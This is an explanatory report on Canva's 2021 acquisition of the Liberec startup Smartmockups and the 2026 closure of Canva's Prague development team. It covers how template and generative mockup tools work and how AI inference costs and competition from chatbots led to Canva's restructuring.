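# Canva's closure of software development in Prague, November 2026

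## Canva, Smartmockups and the 2021 purchase

In 2026 the Australian design-software company Canva essentially ended software development in Prague, where it employed about 50 people, and gave notice to the great majority of them. The main source for the Prague events is a short article by Jan Sedlák on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, *Trh s AI má další oběť* ("The AI market has another victim"). The cuts were part of Canva's worldwide restructuring. The Prague unit grew out of Smartmockups, a startup from the north Bohemian city of Liberec that Canva bought in 2021.

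### Canva and the mockup

Canva makes a browser-based design tool meant for people who have never learned professional graphics software. A user picks a template for a poster, a presentation or a social-media post, drags text and pictures into it, and saves the result. Melanie Perkins, Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams founded the company, which has its main campus in Sydney. Canva's *Key Company Information* dates the founding to 2012 and the product launch to 2013, and sources use either year as the company's starting date.

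Most of Canva's editing tools are free, and the company earns money from subscriptions. Canva Pro gives access to the whole library of more than 100 million pictures, videos and sound clips, and adds features such as one-click removal of a photograph's background. Canva for Teams sells the same to groups, while schools and nonprofit organisations get their versions free. A new feature can justify its cost by attracting people to the free version or giving them a reason to subscribe, which helps explain why Canva kept buying small companies with one good tool each.

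Canva was already large when it came to Liberec, and it kept growing. When it had about 150 million monthly users, it said it was profitable, with annualised revenue above $1.7 billion and more than 4,000 staff. Gordon (2026) reported in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* that it had more than 265 million users by April 2026.

A mockup is a realistic picture of a design on a product, such as a logo on a T-shirt, made without producing the product. An online shop can use one to show a printed mug before anyone has printed it, and a web designer can show a client a picture of the new site on a phone in someone's hand. A promotional story on the Smartmockups website described an ordinary use: a designer named Petra shows her clients mockups of banners, roll-ups and business cards while she is still working on them, so that the finished prints don't unpleasantly surprise them.

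Designers traditionally made such pictures by hand in Photoshop, Adobe's professional image editor. A mockup generator instead provides a library of prepared scenes, each with a blank surface. The user uploads an image, and the software fits it to the surface and returns the finished picture within seconds. The quality of the picture depends on the software, but the generator's usefulness also depends heavily on how many scenes the library contains.

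### From side project to subscription

Ondřej Nekvinda, called Andrew in most English-language sources, and Lukáš Zajíc built their generator because they could not find a professional and affordable way to present web design projects to clients, according to the firm's own account in Motherbase's company database entry, *Smartmockups*. In February 2016 they posted a first version on Product Hunt, a website where developers show new software and users comment on it. Product Hunt's *The makers behind Smartmockups* lists both men as the makers of three more launches up to June 2018.

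The comments under those launches are the best record of how the business developed. The founders wrote them at the time for possible buyers, so the dates and prices are reliable, but the rest is somewhat optimistic.

The free website came first, and Nekvinda called it "a small side project" in *Smartmockups App*. In July 2016 he and Zajíc began selling a desktop program with more than 200 premium mockups, changeable backgrounds and scenes that showed a design on several devices at once. Nekvinda told one early customer that they had wanted a tool like this for their own freelance and agency work. Another commenter asked why they had built a desktop program when everyone else was moving to the web. Nekvinda answered that people who use a tool every day are more comfortable with a desktop program, and that it was easier to charge for because on the web they would have had to choose between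 a subscription and a fee per picture. The commenter was not quite persuaded. He said he needed a mockup only now and then, and would have paid for a single image if he had found the right one.

That exchange showed the problem that occupied the founders for the next two years. They sold the program for a one-time fee, which brought in money only when a new customer arrived, while Zajíc was promising existing customers new mockups every Monday. In August 2017, Zajíc announced the second version in *Smartmockups App 2.0*. It was a complete rewrite with over 400 templates, including the first T-shirts and caps, and owners of the old version got it for free. One of them said he would gladly have paid. Nekvinda replied that they wanted everybody on the latest release so they wouldn't have to maintain old ones, but that they were looking for ways to make the product sustainable in the longer term.

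Their first remedy was a marketplace where outside sellers could offer bundles of mockups. They quietly shut it down a few weeks after opening it. In *Smartmockups 3.0*, Zajíc called it their biggest mistake so far. He wrote that they had spent a couple of months on it, found that they were competing with themselves, and left customers unsure whether to buy a bundle or the premium plan.

The lasting remedy was a subscription, which Nekvinda had avoided in 2016. In June 2018 the founders merged the free website and the paid program into a single service, Smartmockups Premium. About 200 mockups stayed free, and more than 800 others required a regular fee. A team plan covered up to ten people for one price. The same release added a 3D rendering engine that could bend a flat image around a curved surface, making realistic mugs, cups and cans possible. This widened the market beyond people showing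 screens to include people selling products.

In the discussion of the 2018 release, Nekvinda said new mockups were their top priority and that they had just hired their first employees exclusively to produce them. Zajíc invited photographers and other mockup makers to submit work for payment. Although software did the fitting, a person had to prepare every scene in the library, and the library was much of what subscribers paid for.

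Smartmockups seems to have grown on its own income. GetLatka's *Smartmockups revenue, CEO Lukáš Zajíc, team size, customer count, churn, and more* describes the firm as self-funded. GetLatka is a weak source, since the same profile lists zero employees, but the founders' constant worry about pricing fits a firm that relied on customer revenue.

Smartmockups users made more than 3 million mockups in 2020, according to EU-Startups' *Global design platform Canva acquires two word class European innovators*, and they ranged from beginners in e-commerce to Fortune 500 companies. The library had 1,000 types of mockup in 2018 and, according to Mergr's *Smartmockups s.r.o. Overview*, more than 6,000 by about the time of the sale. The 2020 mockup count and the library's size at the sale both come from the company's own publicity. Neither is a good guide to revenue, because anyone could make mockups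 on the free plan, and GetLatka has no revenue figure. Motherbase gives only a rough indication of staff size, estimating 29 employees in an entry that already describes the firm as part of Canva.

### The purchase of February 2021

Canva announced two acquisitions on 22 February 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Australia’s Canva Buys European Design Startups to Fuel Growth* (2021) reported that Canva took full control of Kaleido, an Austrian company working on AI for images, and bought Smartmockups.

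Kaleido, the better known of the two companies, made remove.bg, which removes the background from a photograph in one click, and Unscreen, which does the same for video. Kaleido (2021) reported that it had 25 AI specialists in Vienna and that people had made more than a billion photos and videos with its technology in 2020, over 300 times the number of mockups made with Smartmockups that year. It too had grown without investors, having turned down several offers. Its co-founder Benjamin Groessing said it had been profitable from the first day, according to Tech.eu's *Graphic design platform Canva acquires two European tech startups*.

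Canva did not publish what it paid for either firm, according to Startup Daily's *Canva buys two design startups after doubling its monthly users* and ChannelNews' *Aussie Canva Buys Two European Startups In Fierce Growth Strategy*. EU-Startups, in its passage on Kaleido, expected a value between the high tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions, without naming a currency or a source. For Smartmockups alone, ONE's *Smartmockups*, an entry in a startup database on a Spanish government website, gives €1.2 million, also without a source. Such databases often use calculated figures where reported ones are missing. If this unconfirmed figure is roughly right, Smartmockups was a very small part of what Canva spent on the two firms.

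Canva could afford the purchases. ChannelNews reported that it had raised $60 million in June 2020 at a valuation of $6 billion, up from $3.2 billion. When Canva announced the deals, it also said it had reached 50 million monthly users, after gaining more than 25 million in twelve months. Kaleido's statement and the European reports still used an older figure of 40 million. Obrecht, the chief operating officer, connected the two deals with a pandemic year in which everyone had moved online. He told an interviewer that businesses now had to communicate in pictures, and that the acquisitions would help Canva become "that collaborative visual communications platform for the world".

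In a second statement, which Startup Daily quoted, Obrecht spoke of investing in "the design AI and automation space". Seb Ruiz, who ran Canva's apps and integrations, gave the background remover as an example of an AI tool and realistic mockups at the click of a button as an example of design automation. In 2021, then, Canva was buying Smartmockups for its library of mockups and a clever way of filling them in, and was looking to its Vienna purchase for AI.

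The sellers wanted to reach more users. Nekvinda told EU-Startups that 36% of consumers were now shopping online, up from 28% before the pandemic, and that millions of people were starting small businesses on the side. All of them needed pictures of their goods. Canva already had those people as users, and they could put Smartmockups' scenes straight into their shop fronts. Smartmockups had spent years working out how to charge occasional users, so joining a company that already had tens of millions of them and a working subscription was obviously attractive, though Nekvinda did not say this publicly.

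Groessing expected to expand his team and his product. Tech.eu reported that Kaleido planned to hire another 30 people in Vienna, which would have more than doubled the team. The reports of the sale mention no such plan for Liberec. Kaleido also promised remove.bg users that nothing would change for them.

Kaleido and Smartmockups were both to keep working autonomously from their existing locations. Canva had already gained a team in Berlin in 2019 by buying Pexels and Pixabay, two libraries of free stock photographs. In February 2022 it bought Flourish, a London company whose software turns tables of data into charts. Up to then, Canva had tended to buy small European specialists, leave their staff where they were, and build their products into Canva. The companies stayed separate for different lengths of time. Canva later still described Kaleido as an independent company that worked closely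 with it, whereas Smartmockups closed its own website in September 2024.

### From Liberec to Prague

At the time of the sale, EU-Startups and Tech.eu both placed Smartmockups in Liberec, about a hundred kilometres north of Prague. By the time of the closure, Canva's Czech base was in Prague. Sedlák writes that Canva's development in Prague arose in 2021 with the acquisition. The Prague operation did grow out of that purchase, but the team Canva bought was in Liberec. Neither Sedlák nor Canva's Czech recruitment profiles give a date or a reason for the move.

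Job advertisements narrow down the date. In one, Canva was looking for a technical lead for a Smartmockups team of four engineers. It offered remote work anywhere in the Czech Republic or Slovakia, mentioned "fancy Prague WeWork offices" (WeWork rents out shared office space), and told applicants they did not have to come from Liberec or Prague. The listing is dated May 2025, but the text must be much older, because it gives Canva 85 million users. At the growth rate Canva reported for the year to February 2021, it would have reached that number around the middle of 2022. The list of benefits mentions 50 million users, a figure evidently left over from an even earlier version.

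By about 2022 the team had desks in Prague but still thought of Liberec as one of its two homes. Canva's *Product designer Smartmockups*, a later advertisement written after the company had passed 100 million monthly users, placed the job in Prague. By October 2025 Canva's *3D Designer* (2025) was describing the city as home to part of its European operations. At least one database, Motherbase, lists an office in Palachova Street, Liberec, beside a company description that includes totals for the whole of 2021. This is weak evidence that the team still worked there, because the address may have been out of date.

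The team probably moved to Prague gradually, since it hired remotely across two countries. Once it wanted a shared office, Prague was the natural place for one because it had more engineers and designers to recruit. This is an inference from the advertisements, none of which explains the choice of city.

By the time Welcome to the Jungle published *Canva CZ*, a recruitment profile, the Czech team was based in Prague and traced its beginnings to Liberec. The team had also grown. StartupJobs' recruitment profile, *Canva*, lists 50 people, the same number that Sedlák reported at the closure. Nekvinda had stayed to run the team. *Canva CZ* describes him as leader of the whole Czech team since the purchase, focused mostly on the engineers. How to Web's *Andrew Nekvinda*, a conference biography from when Canva had more than 230 million monthly users, calls him Head of Canva Czech Republic, in charge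 of a growing team at the company's "European campus in Prague".

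## What the Czech teams built for Canva, 2021 to 2026

For more than two years after the purchase, the Czech team maintained both Smartmockups.com, a paid website, and similar mockup tools that it built inside Canva. In August 2023 Smartmockups decided to close the website. It said it wanted to concentrate on Canva, where people could use mockups alongside the other editing tools.

### From website to feature

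The wind-down took just over a year and was scheduled around customers' subscriptions. Customers could no longer renew annual plans from 27 September 2023, so the last of these would expire by the time the site closed on 27 September 2024. Monthly subscribers could renew until 31 July 2024 and then use the site as free users until it closed.

On 30 September 2023 the team stopped adding mockups and features. Paying customers received no new mockups in the last year, although the founders had once promised something new every Monday. Smartmockups apologised for this in *What about new content?* but still invited requests for new mockups, because it was now making them for Canva.

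Customers could keep using the pictures they had already made, even commercially, according to Smartmockups' *Can I use your mockups after the shutdown?* According to its *What happens with my saved work?*, the company could not move saved work into Canva, so customers had to download it themselves, and the licence did not allow them to export empty mockups. For example, a designer could download a picture of her poster on a café wall, but not the blank wall to reuse with another poster.

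People who made mockups in bulk lost the most. Smartmockups' *How to download mockups in bulk?* explains that a paying customer of the old site could save a collection of favourite scenes, upload a design once and download it on all of them in a single file. The site could also capture a web page from its address and put it on a laptop screen in a mockup. Canva's *Smartmockups Transition and Workarounds* lists both features as missing after the site closed, along with collections, video uploads and some of the mockups. It suggests putting several mockups into one document to download them together, and taking screenshots by hand. This list is weak evidence because it is undated and comes from what looks like a copy of Canva's help text on another company's support site.

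Occasional users probably gained from the change. They could open the mockup tool from Canva's homepage or while editing a design and, according to Smartmockups, put the finished picture straight into a new Canva document. A shop owner making an advertisement no longer had to download the picture from one service and upload it to another. Canva later added video mockups, a mobile version and automatic cropping, according to *Create mockups using images or designs*, another apparent copy of Canva's help text.

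### How a template becomes a picture

Template-based generators work in much the same way. Smartmockups described its version of most of the steps in *How to create a custom mockup?*, a guide for customers who wanted to make their own templates. Canva's tool may differ in the details.

The work begins with a picture of a blank product, either a photograph or an artist's render of a 3D model. The person preparing the template marks the area where the design will go, which Smartmockups called the placeholder. On a flat surface, such as a poster or a phone screen, marking the four corners is enough.

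The software then has to fit a rectangular design into an area that is usually not a rectangle, because the camera has seen the product at an angle. Take a square poster lying on a table, seen from its near edge. Let x run from 0 to 1 across the poster, and y from 0 at the near edge to 1 at the far edge. One possible perspective warp moves each point (x, y) of the design to the point (x', y') in the photograph:

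x' = (4x + 2y) / (1 + y)

y' = 4y / (1 + y)

The two near corners go to (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the two far corners go to (1, 2) and (3, 2). The square becomes a trapezoid 4 units wide at the bottom, 2 units wide at the top and 2 units high. The centre of the design, (0.5, 0.5), lands at (2, 1.33), two thirds of the way up.

The centre lands above the halfway point because the near half of a poster on a table takes up more of the view than the far half. The divisor 1 + y produces this effect. It represents distance from the camera and grows from 1 at the near edge to 2 at the far edge, where things look half as wide because they are twice as far away. A program that only squeezed each row of the design to fit the trapezoid would put the centre at (2, 1), and the poster would look like a trapezoid standing upright. The diagonals can be used to check the result. A perspective warp keeps straight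 lines straight, so the centre of the square has to land where the trapezoid's diagonals cross, at (2, 1.33).

Every perspective warp has this form, with eight numbers that can vary. Marking the four corners is enough to determine them because each corner has two coordinates, which gives eight conditions.

In practice, software runs the calculation backwards, because working forwards could leave gaps where the warp stretches the design. OpenCV, a free image-processing library, works out which point of the design belongs at each pixel of the finished picture. In the poster example, the reversed formulas are y = y' / (4 − y') and x = (2x' − y') / (2(4 − y')), so the point (2, 1), halfway up the trapezoid, takes its colour from (0.5, 0.33), a third of the way up the design.

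Mugs and T-shirts are not flat, so four corners are not enough to fit a design to them. Smartmockups let the template's maker lay a grid over the placeholder and drag its points until the grid followed the surface. For small folds in cloth, a common technique is a displacement map, a grey version of the photograph in which brightness controls how far the design shifts. Middle grey means no shift. If white means a shift of 10 pixels, a spot halfway between middle grey and white shifts the design by 5. Stripes in the design therefore bend with the cloth. However, any dark patch has the same effect as a fold, so a stain on the shirt will bend the stripes too.

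A mask then limits where the design can appear. If a strap crosses the front of a bag, the print has to disappear behind it. Smartmockups provided an eraser for removing the covered parts of the placeholder. Adobe describes how to do this manually in Photoshop: the user selects the object and attaches a mask to a group of layers, which keeps everything in the group inside the object's outline.

The design now has the right shape but still looks like a sticker, because it has no shadows. The usual remedy is to multiply the design's brightness by that of the product beneath it, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If a white T-shirt has a brightness of 0.95 in the light and 0.6 in a fold, a design colour of 0.8 comes out as 0.76 in the light and 0.48 in the fold, and the print looks like part of the cloth. On a black shirt with a brightness of 0.1, the same colour would come out as 0.08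 and almost vanish, so dark products need a separate layer of highlights and shadows. Smartmockups' editor turned multiplication on automatically when it detected a white product.

A final layer can go on top, such as a thumb over the edge of a phone or a reflection on its glass.

A person does nearly all of this work once, when preparing the template. The software can then repeat the calculation for any number of designs with almost no extra work. According to Smartmockups' *How to create a mockup?*, the old site also fitted the uploaded design for the customer, chose a colour for the product and offered a palette of the design's five main colours.

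Canva later also automated part of the preparation. In a feature called Create Your Own Mockup, the user supplies a photograph and the software looks for suitable surfaces in it. Canva advised people to use flat, simple surfaces and uncluttered backgrounds, so difficult scenes evidently still came out better when a person had prepared them. Adobe's drawing program Illustrator has a similar feature. According to Adobe's *Create mockups for images*, the user either selects a drawing and a photograph together and presses a button, or chooses a free template.

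### The same picture without a template

A generative image model is an AI model that produces or edits pictures from a written request or an example image. It can make a mockup without a template. For example, a user can upload a logo and ask to see it on a canvas bag hanging from a café chair. Nobody needs to have photographed such a bag, because the model has learned what bags, chairs and printed cloth look like from a huge number of pictures, many with descriptions, and it generates the whole scene at once.

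Many of these models use a method called diffusion. During training, the developers add random noise to pictures, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in a series of steps. The request and the uploaded logo influence every estimate, so the noise gradually turns into a bag with that logo on it. When the perspective and folds look right, it is because the model learned from many pictures in which they were right, not because a separate formula handles them.

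A template generator copies the customer's design, then bends and darkens it, while a generative model redraws it. By 2026 the better models could usually reproduce a simple logo or a short line of text, but generative models do not guarantee an exact copy. The small print on a label or a precise brand colour may change slightly, so somebody has to check. Online shops have another problem, because the model also draws the product and may give a T-shirt a collar that the real one doesn't have.

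Templates are therefore still better when the design has to be exact or many pictures have to match. A shop can use one template to show twenty designs on the same shirt, in the same light and from the same angle, in moments. Each picture from a generative model also has an inference cost, the cost of the computing needed every time a user runs an AI feature.

Generative models offer more variety than template libraries. A user can ask for a bag on a café chair in the snow, whereas a library has that scene only if somebody prepared it. Changing the season, the background or the person wearing the shirt takes another sentence. A model can also rearrange a design to fit a product of a different shape, whereas a warp has to stretch it. The design-software company Sourceful demonstrated this in April 2025 by fitting square artwork to a thin chocolate bar. Its *Instant Mockups* still listed real-life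 scenes, several products in one picture and finer control of the viewing angle as future work. That was one vendor's position about a year and a half before the Prague closure, and image models improved a great deal in between.

The methods also combine well. A user can generate an empty scene and then place the exact design on it with a warp and a mask. Recraft, a company known for its image generator, has users drag their artwork onto a mockup frame, then adjust its transparency and mask it. Canva blurs the difference further by promoting its tool in *AI Mockup Generator* as a way to make "AI-generated mockups", although the instructions there have the user choose a mockup from a collection and drag an image into it. The product still depended on templates, even if it also used AI.

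The threat to the Czech team was more to its template library than to its software, and subscribers had largely been paying for the library. A large library is worth less once users can get a scene by describing it, even if templates remain better for exact work. Canva was also moving in this direction. Tolomia (2026), in *Canva is betting its future on an AI overhaul*, described a rebuilt Canva in which AI agents respond to written requests instead of relying on templates as before. That change concerned Canva's design templates in general, and it is not known how many people stopped using mockup templates because of it.

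### What Canva was hiring for in Prague

Canva's job advertisements are the best evidence of what its Czech staff did in these years. An advertisement shows that Canva planned a post but does not prove that anyone filled it. Listing dates can also mislead, since job boards republish old advertisements.

The oldest advertisement, probably written around 2022, was for the technical lead of the four Smartmockups engineers, at 120,000 to 160,000 crowns a month. Canva wanted the team to automate the making of images and videos, so automation was part of its job almost from the start.

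Canva kept hiring for its mockups team after the old website closed. A Czech job board listed Canva's *Java Backend Engineer* (2024) on 28 September 2024, the day after the closure, and *Senior Frontend Engineer* a day later. Both posts were in the mockups team, and the board still named the employer as Smartmockups. Closing the site was evidently a change of product, not the start of a retreat from Prague.

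Three weeks later the board listed an opening at Canva for an *Engineering Manager (Frontend)* to lead four to eight engineers. The Prague team was responsible for the Mockups product throughout Canva and worked closely with product teams in Australia. The manager would have to deliver new features without breaking other parts of the Canva editor. The team already used 3D graphics, WebGL, which lets a web page draw with the computer's graphics chip, and generative AI, the same kind of AI that was making templates less necessary.

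They were also trying to move beyond photographed templates. In early October 2024, Canva listed a job, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, for a specialist to build features that turn flat images into 3D models. A photograph fixes the camera angle and the light. With a 3D model, software can rotate the product, move the light and recalculate the perspective and shadows, while keeping the customer's design exact. The Czech team was working on a couple of 3D products that Canva had not yet launched. Whether either reached users is unknown.

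A year later 3D had become the main ambition. In October 2025 Canva was hiring a designer for its "3D & Mockups" group in Prague, and told applicants that mockups remained part of the foundation but "our future is deeply rooted in 3D". The new designer would work with two other 3D designers, a graphic specialist, an art director and a content lead. The team made realistic models of products Canva prints for customers, such as business cards, packaging and clothing, and prepared them for display in a browser. Canva wanted the designer to experiment with scripts to automate repetitive tasks, but most of the job was skilled manual work in Blender, a 3D modelling program.

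In December 2025, Canva's *Senior Frontend Engineer (Graphics & WebGL)* (2025) advertised a Prague post in another team, Photo AI. The engineer would build AI-assisted editing effects into Canva's photo editor, make them run quickly in the browser and handle practical matters such as undoing an edit. The team also included backend and machine-learning engineers, a product manager and a designer. Some of them may have worked elsewhere, perhaps in Vienna, where Canva had employed image-AI specialists since it bought Kaleido.

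Two other advertisements show that Canva used Prague, or at least considered using it, for more than graphics. In October 2024, Canva advertised for a *Senior Technical Program Manager* to coordinate its AI Research group, which developed generative AI with Canva's own models and those of other companies. The manager could work remotely from the Czech Republic, Austria, Germany or the United Kingdom, so the post may never have been in Prague.

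In October 2025 Canva was setting up its first regional team for Germany, Poland, Turkey and the Netherlands. It wanted an analyst in Prague to study how people in those countries used Canva, whether they kept using it and whether they paid (Canva, *Senior Data Scientist*, 2025). The job did not involve building the product. The Czech Republic was not one of the four markets, so Canva evidently chose Prague as a place to employ people rather than for its local customers.

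By the end of 2025, the Prague operation had plans well beyond the mockup library that Canva had bought. A programmer had written in June 2024 that it was often unclear where development would go next, in a comment on *Canva CZ s.r.o*, the company's page on Atmoskop, a Czech site where staff review their employers. Most of the other comments were warm, and one manager called working there the job of a lifetime. All ten comments on display came from current employees in the same month, which suggests that somebody had asked the staff to write them.

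### Staff numbers and the office

The sources put the staff of Canva CZ at anything from about 30 to about 50.

| Staff | Source | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | Atmoskop | Undated; the reviews beside it are from June 2024 |
| 40 | Canva, on Welcome to the Jungle | Undated; probably March 2023 or later |
| 50 | Canva, on StartupJobs | Undated |
| About 50 | Sedlák | November 2026 |

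The date for the second figure is based on another part of the same profile, where Canva introduced a product manager who had joined in March 2023. Three of the four figures could come from almost any point after the purchase, so the column doesn't establish that the team grew steadily from 30 to 50, though it may have. The figures may also count different groups, because the Welcome to the Jungle profile covers the Czech Republic and Slovakia, while Sedlák counted people in Prague, and the team had several remote workers. About 50 is the best figure for the end of the period.

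The StartupJobs profile also introduces sixteen employees by first name and role. Seven were software engineers or technical leads and one was a tester. Five worked on design and content, including the art director and a 3D designer. The other three were the head of the Czech group, the product lead and a personnel manager. The profile was a recruitment page that showed only selected employees, so the proportions are only a rough guide, but they fit a product that needed images as well as code.

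The Prague office once used rented WeWork desks, but by 2026 it occupied a renovated space joining three buildings on Na Příkopě, one of the main shopping streets in the city centre. On 24 July 2026 Canva advertised for someone to run the office during a colleague's maternity leave. The job involved working there four days a week, organising events, managing its budget and dealing with suppliers and local authorities, according to Canva's *Workplace Experience Specialist* (2026). Canva also said the person would shape how "a few hundred people" experienced the company every day. The office had about 50 people, so the phrase may have come from an advertisement for a larger site.

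The post suggests that in late July, less than four months before the closure became public, the people responsible for the office expected to keep running it. Because the post was a temporary replacement, it is not evidence that Canva meant to expand in Prague.

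## AI costs, slower growth and the restructuring of 4 November 2026

In August 2026, Canva cut its forecast of revenue growth for the year from 30% to 20%, weeks after advertising for someone to run the Prague office. Three months later the company, which had been known for avoiding layoffs, announced a restructuring that affected 1,271 people, or 22% of its staff.

### Canva's record on layoffs

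In March 2023, when many technology companies were cutting staff, Canva was moving people into new jobs inside the company. Burton and Confino (2023), in *The $26 billion design startup Canva refuses to conduct layoffs*, described this as a refusal to lay anyone off. Such a policy is easiest to keep while a company is growing, because people whose work disappears can usually fill vacancies elsewhere in the company. Canva reportedly added 1,000 employees in 2024 and had more than 5,000 by early 2025.

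Despite the policy, Canva dismissed 10 of its 12 technical writers in March 2025. Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?* reported that Canva had earlier directed them to use AI. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that managers thought AI could take over much of the writing. The ten writers made up about 0.2% of the staff.

Canva bought Leonardo.AI, an Australian image-generation startup, in 2024. In early 2026 the newspaper The Australian reported that Canva had "quietly benched" Leonardo's AI video unit, and that staff there expected many or even most of their jobs to go. Canva denied it and said it was only speeding up an integration it had always planned, according to Capital Brief's *Canva rules out job cuts as part of Leonardo AI integration*.

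That spring Cliff Obrecht, the chief operating officer, alarmed a much larger group with an internal Slack message about the AI company Anthropic, which had shipped 73 releases in 52 days. He warned that Canva would not be competitive unless it worked "at this velocity", according to Capital Brief's *‘This is a new bar’*. He attached a picture showing that Anthropic had about 2,300 to 2,500 employees, roughly half as many as Canva. Staff could easily take this as a hint that Canva had too many people. Obrecht deleted the message within hours, after complaints. Melanie Perkins, the chief executive, then reassured employees that things were going well, and a spokesperson said there were no plans for layoffs, Capital Brief reported.

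The spokesperson's statement in spring that Canva had no plans for layoffs may have been true at the time. Perkins later wrote that she had decided after months of thinking, so she may have started in the summer. But the statement was not a promise about November, and Canva's position had weakened since 2023, when it refused layoffs on principle.

Several reports called the November cuts Canva's first round of job cuts, which is true only if a "round" means cuts across the whole company. The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* described them as the first round since the company's founding in 2013, and Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026) used a similar phrase. But Canva had already dismissed the technical writers, and Information Age's *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026)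 mentions more than 30 finance jobs that Canva reportedly cut earlier in 2026. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*, was more precise, writing that Canva had so far avoided a reduction "of this scale".

### Why a popular feature became a problem

In April 2026 Canva launched Canva AI 2.0, the agent-based version of its product. Obrecht described the two years of work behind it as a change from "a design platform with AI tools" to "an AI platform with design tools", according to Capital Brief. He told Fortune (2026) at the launch, "If we're not going to disrupt ourselves, then we're going to be disrupted." The new version let users describe a design and get one made of separate layers, which they could edit by hand. It could also do web research, scheduling and some coding. Canva had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI and acquisitions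 to reach this point, Quartz (2026) reported, and had just bought two more companies, the agent-building platform Simtheory and the marketing-automation firm Ortto.

People used the new features more than Canva had expected. This raised its costs so much that Canva slowed the rollout, The Information reported in August.

Heavy use of AI features can reduce Canva's profits, because subscribers pay a fixed fee however much they use the product. This worked for Canva's older tools, since one more use of a finished template cost almost nothing. A generative feature adds an inference cost with every use, because a large model has to run on expensive chips. An agent can be especially expensive, since it may run models many times to plan a design, write the text, make the pictures and correct the result.

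In an invented example, a subscriber pays $12 a month and costs Canva $2 to serve without AI, and each AI task costs Canva 10 cents. If she runs 20 tasks a month, Canva keeps $8. At 100 tasks it keeps nothing, and at 150 it loses $5. If there are also ten free users for every subscriber, each running ten tasks a month, together they cost Canva another $10, which is more than it keeps from the subscriber who runs 20 tasks.

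Free users were a particular problem for Canva because it had so many of them. *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot*, an article of uncertain origin, reports Obrecht as saying that serving them had cost very little before AI and that "those costs became much higher" with it. Canva's prices were consistent with this, since free users got only a limited allowance of AI credits, while the $100-a-month AI pass offered a larger one. The allowance limits what a free user can cost, and the pass makes the heaviest users pay for more of what they use. However, a tight allowance also gives people less chance to discover that they want the paid version.

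High computing costs reduced Canva's profit and also indirectly slowed its growth. Canva had been counting on the new AI features to bring in subscribers, so when it held them back to save money, it lost some of the sales in its forecast.

### Outside models and Canva's own

Canva blamed its lower forecast on the soaring cost of running frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Canva’s backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation*. Frontier models are the most capable AI models, which a few companies build and rent out. The rent has to cover the supplier's computing and research, and usually some profit. A customer can negotiate, change suppliers or send easy requests to a cheaper model, but it can't redesign the model to do its own job more efficiently. Some suppliers also compete with Canva. OpenAI and Google, for example, both rent out models and run chatbots that can make a poster.

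A company with its own model avoids the supplier's margin but has to pay for development first. To continue the invented example, suppose a model of Canva's own would cost $20 million to develop and would reduce the cost of a task from 10 cents to 6. Canva would need 500 million tasks to recover the $20 million. A small startup could not expect to reach that number, but Canva, with 265 million users, would need only about two tasks per user.

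In October 2026 Canva introduced Craft, the first large image-generation model its research group had developed. At the end of the month, about a week before the restructuring, it announced Brush, a model that understands and edits designs. According to Canva, Brush was up to 69% faster than its previous design agent on general editing and 46% cheaper per editing task (Greenwood, 2026, *Canva exit package praised as tech company announces layoffs*). Both models came too late to save the August forecast.

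Costs had been falling before then. Perkins told Fortune (2026) in August that Canva had reduced the cost per task by nearly 90% since April, and that users were creating three times as many designs as with the previous version of Canva AI. These two figures can't be multiplied to find the change in total cost, because the fall in cost is measured from the launch of AI 2.0, while the rise in use is measured against the older product. If a task on the new system had at first cost 20 times as much as on the old one (another invented number), a 90% reduction would still leave it twice as expensive, and three times as many designs would cost six times as much as before the launch. Perkins's figures show rapid progress but not that the problem was over, and she said that Canva was still working on the economics.

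Other design companies had similar trouble. Figma, whose software is popular with professional app and website designers, reported that its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from 27% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second. It expected revenue to grow by 36% in the third quarter, after 48% in the second. Both companies were still growing fast by ordinary standards, so Canva's costs probably did not come from bad management alone.

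### Competition from chatbots

Canva could not protect its profits by charging more for AI or offering less of it, because its users could go elsewhere. In April 2026, the month of Canva's relaunch, OpenAI released an image model that was better at making useful designs such as posters. The Information reported that over the following months Canva noticed more of its users turning to ChatGPT instead. The article cites one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and gives no number, but it is the most direct evidence that Canva was losing work to a general chatbot.

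Somebody who needs one poster for a school fair and already uses ChatGPT or Google's Gemini can ask for the poster there and pay nothing extra. She may not be able to move the headline as precisely as in Canva, but for a single poster she may not care. Google can also include design features in Workspace, its package of office software, which many businesses already pay for. Canva has to persuade the same people to open, and preferably pay for, another product.

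The State of AI, a website about the industry, instead attributed Canva's August troubles entirely to the unexpected cost of AI and ruled out a loss of market share. That is too confident given what The Information had heard, and the two problems are hard to separate. Canva had to offer expensive AI features partly because users could get something similar elsewhere. Offering them freely would raise its costs, but restricting them might lead more people to leave. Hinchliffe called this combination a "double-whammy".

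In September Canva was also promoting itself as an alternative to Microsoft Office and Google Workspace, and said its users made nearly 3,000 presentations and 1,000 documents every minute. Cameron Adams, the chief product officer, told Fortune (2026) that the established office products were "a bit old-school". A company that keeps its presentations and documents in Canva is less likely to leave than someone who makes an occasional poster. However, expanding into office work also put Canva in more direct competition with Microsoft and Google.

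### Slower growth and a lower valuation

Canva's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $921.9 million, 25.2% more than a year earlier. The company had planned on 30% growth for the year. For full-year growth to be 20%, revenue would probably have to grow much more slowly in the second half.

The quarterly figures imply revenue of about $736 million in the second quarter of 2025, so revenue for the full year was probably around $3 billion. On that basis, the lower forecast meant about $300 million less revenue in 2026 than Canva had planned. Quartz and Fortune both put 2025 revenue at $4 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the quarterly figure, because four quarters like the second quarter of 2026 would bring in only $3.7 billion. The $4 billion may be an annualised figure, projected from the latest month or quarter, or it may measure something other than accounting revenue.

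Investors reacted quickly. In August, Blackbird, Canva's largest venture-capital backer, and Airtree, another early investor, cut their valuation of the company by 17%, from $42 billion to $34.9 billion. The old figure came from a sale of employees' shares in 2025. *Question marks over valuation as Canva makes AI pivot* (Shilovsky, 2026) reports a larger fall in Canva's own valuation, from $40 billion to $31 billion. Canva is not listed on a stock exchange, so all of these figures are estimates or prices from private sales.

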